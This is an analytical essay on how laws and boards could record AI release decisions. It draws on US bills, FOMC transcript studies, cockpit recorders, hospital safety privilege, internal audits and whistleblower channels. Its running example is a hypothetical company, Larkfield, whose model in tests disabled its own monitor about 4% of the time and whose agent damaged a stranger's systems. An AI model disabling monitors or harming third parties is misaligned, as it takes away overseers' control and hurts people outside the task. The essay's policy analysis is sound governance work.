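Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the Democrat Lori Trahan is among the cosponsors. The sponsors' summary lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license the organisations that do the reviews. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are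 lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

This resembles the Illinois approach on a national scale. It would produce plans and audit reports, and auditors would presumably ask for evidence of how a company followed its plan. The summary lists no duty to record or keep internal deliberations.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. That could have put both the staff channel and the Illinois audit at risk. Trahan's later, revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and would set no binding federal safety standards.

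Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Applicants for approval normally have to file their evidence, as drug companies do, so the regulator would probably have its own copy of the test results and the company's case for release, even if the company deleted the originals. But the file would include an internal memo recommending delay only if the rules required the company to submit contrary views.

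The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at Larkfield might have heard about the 4% figure before the directors voted, even if no one had put it on a slide. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. A company whose agent had damaged a stranger's systems would then have more reason to expect a lawsuit, so its duty to stop deleting messages would tend to begin sooner. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed.

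## Do recording duties make boards more careful or less candid?

None of those bills would require directors to record why they chose to release a model. A legislature could add that requirement, which might improve decisions but might also lead directors to hold their candid discussions where investigators can't review them.

### The case for each side

If the law had required each Larkfield director to sign a paragraph of reasons before the release, the director who voted yes because a competitor was launching that month would have had to admit it or find a safety argument she was willing to sign. The two dissenters would have had their objections on file. If the model later hurt someone, an investigator could have compared what the directors expected with what happened, and other companies could have learned from the mistake. A director who knows that outsiders may check her reasoning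 also has a motive to read the test results before she votes.

The opposing argument is that recording duties make boards less candid. Every board should ask of a risky model, "How bad would it be if we shipped it with this problem?", but the question would look terrible in court. Careful people who expect an opponent to read their words stop asking such questions in writing. They phone each other, set their messages to vanish, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can claim privilege. In its case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department showed that Google had taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and ask for advice. Judge Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by the lengths to which the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

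Recording duties can leave directors, as well as investigators, with less information. If Larkfield's head of safety testing expected a plaintiff's lawyer to read her memo to a jury, she might phone the chief executive instead of writing it. Nobody could then forward her written account of the 4% figure to the board, and the approved minutes would look just as reassuring as before.

### The committee that learned it was on the record

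The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but thought that staff erased them. Staff did record over the tapes, but first they typed up nearly verbatim transcripts and kept copies.

Most members of the Federal Reserve (the Fed)'s monetary policy committee, the FOMC, found out in October 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings existed, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later committed to doing the same with new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation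 within the FOMC*). Researchers could test his prediction by comparing what the same people said before and after they expected outsiders to read their words.

The transcripts show disagreement that the vote counts leave out. Greenspan would propose an interest rate, the other members would respond, and then the voting members would vote. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) recorded whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan between 1989 and 1997. By her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement on the rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but dissents made up only 7.5% of the official votes. Some members argued against a proposal and then voted for it, and minutes like Larkfield's would omit their objections.

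In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage used these data to test the effect of publicity. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even when the researchers controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they applied the same model to the official votes, which the Fed had published all along, and found that releasing transcripts had no effect on them.

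The raw counts are less clear-cut. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compares 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after 1993, counting only voting members.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes counted | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| Spoken disagreements followed by a vote in favour | 27 | 16 |
| Official dissents | 35 | 13 |

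Official dissents fell even more steeply than spoken ones, although votes were public in both periods. So something besides the transcripts was probably making the committee more agreeable, and it may have reduced spoken disagreement too. Meade and Stasavage tried to control for such influences statistically, but with one committee and one policy change they couldn't rule out all of them.

Swank and colleagues also suspected that the real debate had moved to unrecorded meetings. In their theory, experts who want to look competent hide disagreement from the public, so if their meetings are published, they hold an unrecorded one first. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, described such a meeting. On the Monday before an FOMC meeting, Greenspan and the other governors in Washington met without the regional Fed bank presidents, who also sit on the committee, and had what Meyer called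 "a much truer give-and-take" than in the official session. But Meyer joined after 1993, so his account can't show that private talks were rarer before the transcripts came out.

### More preparation and less argument

Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as costs. They expected publicity to make members prepare more thoroughly (a discipline effect) but also avoid standing out (a conformity effect). They used software to measure what the nineteen people serving in October 1993 said over the eight years around the change.

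In the part of the meeting on interest-rate policy, the average member spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members' use of numbers rose by 45%. They seem to have been reading out longer, better-researched speeches and replying to each other less. Some of the fall in statements may not be real, because the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts at about this time and may have removed brief interruptions.

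To get around such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, while changes in the economy or in the editing should affect everyone. After 1993, newer members brought more figures and a wider range of topics to the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance. In the policy discussion, where they had to react to Greenspan, they participated less. Compared with a colleague who had twenty more years at the Fed, a newcomer reduced their questions by an additional amount equal to about half the earlier average. Newcomers also became slightly less likely to use the language of dissent, but that result is fragile. The difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used Meade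 and Stasavage's coding of dissent.

Newcomers nevertheless gained influence. The topics they raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, later discussed. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. They added that this doesn't show that interest-rate policy improved, since a member can steer a conversation towards the wrong subject.

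Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of the decisions. They studied 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, using a model in which members care about both the right policy and their own reputations. Disagreement fell on average after 1993, as in the earlier studies. But they estimate that members were more likely to recommend the correct policy when they expected publication. Publicity improved their advice in recessions and worsened it in booms, and the gains outweighed the losses. The main reason was that members who habitually favoured high or low rates toned this down to look like impartial experts.

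This is the most direct evidence that openness can help a committee even while it suppresses dissent, but it depends heavily on the model. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so the researchers inferred the state of the economy partly from economic forecasts and partly from the members' own recommendations. If most members made the same mistake, the researchers might have counted it as a success.

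### From the Fed to a company board

Staff taped the committee's meetings both before and after 1993, and members knew it. After 1993, they also expected outsiders to read the record. The studies therefore measure the effect of publication, and a confidential record might discourage argument less.

The Federal Reserve waits five years before publishing transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings. The delay helps members have a candid exchange of views, according to the Fed's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017). In practice the wait is often longer because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at a time, and many stay closed for about six years, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. The Bank of England waits eight years, the Bank of Japan ten and the European Central Bank twenty.

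Directors of an AI company have more to fear from a record than FOMC members do. No one sues central bankers for damages over their questions about inflation, but a customer or stockholder could use a director's question against her within months. Directors can also keep their discussions off the record more easily. Although the FOMC meets in private, it comes close to following a federal open-government law that discourages members from settling business outside formal meetings. Larkfield's directors can settle almost anything by phone and then hold a short meeting to approve it. A duty to transcribe board meetings would therefore probably reduce candour at an AI company more than the transcripts reduced it at the Fed.

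Committees can also stop keeping records they dislike. Until 1976 the FOMC kept detailed memoranda of its discussions and released them after five years. In February of that year it discussed the implications of losing a freedom-of-information case, according to a Federal Reserve account. In May it stopped keeping the memoranda, saying that the benefits didn't justify the cost. The timing suggests that fear of disclosure played a part, though the committee didn't give that as its reason.

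For AI companies, the Fed evidence supports a written statement of reasons more than a transcript. When Fed members knew that transcripts would be published, they did their best work in the part of the meeting they could prepare for and argued less in the part they couldn't.

### Recording without blame

Other industries have tried to keep full records while limiting who can use them against the people recorded.

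Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder, which captures what the pilots say. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can listen to all of it but may not release the audio. It publishes a transcript of the parts that bear on the accident. People suing over a crash can get more only if a judge reviews the material in private and finds that they couldn't have a fair trial without it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, has barred itself from using the recording to fine them or suspend their licences.

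These limits don't guarantee that a recording survives. Many cockpit recorders keep only the last two hours. When the door plug blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the recorder in time, and it recorded over the whole emergency. Congress has since told the FAA to require recorders that hold 25 hours.

On the same principle, a safety investigator could read everything an AI company's directors said about a model, while a customer's lawyer normally couldn't. The comparison with pilots is imperfect because directors who dislike being recorded can leave the meeting and carry on by phone, which pilots can't do in the middle of a flight.

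Hospitals have a similar protection for written analysis. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body that studies them. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain these reports or use them in court, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime. The Act doesn't protect medical records or other original documents, so an injured patient can still use them to find out what the staff did.

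Larkfield's test logs would be its equivalent of the medical record. Under a law like this, the customer's lawyer could still obtain the logs showing how often the model disabled its monitor, but not an analysis that the safety team had written for an outside safety body, even if the analysis recommended a delay. Staff could then interpret the facts more freely without keeping them from investigators.

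The hospital privilege is much harder to combine with a duty to create records. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the privilege didn't cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to make. A legislature that wanted AI boards to write down their reasons, and wanted to keep those reasons out of court, would need to state both rules explicitly.

Judges have mostly refused to create such a protection themselves. Companies have asked for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover honest reviews of their own conduct. A federal court in Washington recognised something like it in 1970, when it shielded the minutes of hospital staff meetings about a patient's death. But in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let an injured seaman see the minutes of his ship's safety committee. It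 reasoned that companies already have strong motives to review safety, because they want to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. A court would probably treat the minutes of a Larkfield safety committee the same way.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1990, when the University of Pennsylvania tried to withhold confidential reviews of academics from a federal agency investigating discrimination. The justices unanimously ruled against the university. They accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others might support their judgements with specific examples. Hansen and colleagues later found a similar mix of effects at the Fed.

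### An auditor who reports to the directors

Several proposals for AI companies aim to get the benefits of a record without making people afraid to speak. One is an internal audit team, which checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work by Jonas Schuett and explains how an AI developer could set one up.

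Their auditors could examine the model itself, surrounding systems such as monitoring and access controls, or how the company makes decisions, including how it approves releases and how warnings reach the top. Gomez and colleagues think that tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest. Reviews of decision-making are cheaper, interfere less with releases and stay valid longer.

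The proposal would fix the flaw that kept the safety memo from reaching Larkfield's board. An auditor with access to internal reports could have found the 4% figure and taken it to the directors without asking the chief executive. The proposal would also give companies a way to follow the EU's code of practice, whose signatories are asked to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate.

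Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that few people have the expertise to do these audits, that giving auditors access to technical secrets is a security risk, and that it is hard for an employee to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. They also cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss several releases. They suggest combining an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists, and auditing more often where the risks change quickly. But the audit reports would still be ordinary company documents that a plaintiff could demand in a lawsuit, so a company worried about its records might tell the auditor to keep the reports brief.

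### Compulsory reasons for risky decisions

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies document the trade-offs they make between risk and other aims, with the rationale for each. The proposal would add this practice to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A federal body could then certify companies that complied, and in return the government could cap their liability for a catastrophe, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear power operators.

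This would record the reasons that Larkfield's minutes leave out. A Texas law in force since January 2026 might add another incentive. It offers a defence to companies that can show they followed the NIST framework, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A change to the framework could therefore affect what they have to document to use that defence.

People can write down reasons just to satisfy the recording duty. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures and officials practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Kierans and colleagues therefore want the rules to require evidence of real engagement with risks, but a regulator may struggle to tell real engagement from a well-drafted template. It could at least compare the stated reasons with the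 test results and with what happened after the release.

The liability cap is harder to justify. Fear of liability is one reason directors avoid records, so a cap could lead to better ones. But as Kierans and colleagues note, a cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do. If the damage exceeded the cap, victims would go partly uncompensated unless the government paid the rest, and the company would have less to lose from a bad decision.

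### Sealed and delayed records

Central banks are the main model for records that outsiders can read only after a delay. Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the part of a meeting that members prepare and protecting the part in which they argue. They point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setters customarily debate freely one day and read out prepared explanations the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not transcripts of the first.

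Larkfield's directors might argue without a transcript and then each file a signed statement of reasons, which a regulator would hold under seal for several years. This would protect candour better than a duty to record everything. The director who was worried about a competitor could raise it freely, knowing that someone would eventually compare her statement with the outcome. Nobody appears to have worked out this approach in detail for the boards of AI companies.

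A promise of secrecy offers little protection unless a statute backs it. Without one, courts could order a company to hand over the statements in a lawsuit, and stockholders might claim them under Section 220 as records of board action. Delay also does more harm in AI than in central banking. A statement unsealed in 2034 would help historians judge a model released in 2026, but it couldn't warn anyone while people were using the model. The regulator would therefore need immediate access to the statements, though directors may be nearly as guarded with a regulator as with the public.

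### Protecting the people who warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to create an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

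This would fix a problem that better minutes can't, because a board can't record its response to a warning that nobody dared to give. California's staff channel already partly fixes it inside large developers. But the law protects the employee but not her report. A plaintiff could still try to obtain the report, so managers have a reason to discourage frank ones, and the employee has a reason to wonder what the company will do with hers.

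Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish them unless a report reveals a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of an unintended violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days. An AI version could collect reports of near misses from several companies and publish the patterns, which would help a board whose company's tests had missed a problem.

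The objection is that a company might send every embarrassing analysis to the reporting body and then tell a court that all of it was confidential. The hospital law deals with this by excluding original records from the protection, and an AI law would need the same rule for test logs, release approvals and minutes. It would also need to set how long companies must keep the test logs, because plaintiffs who can't see the analysis would have to rely on the logs.
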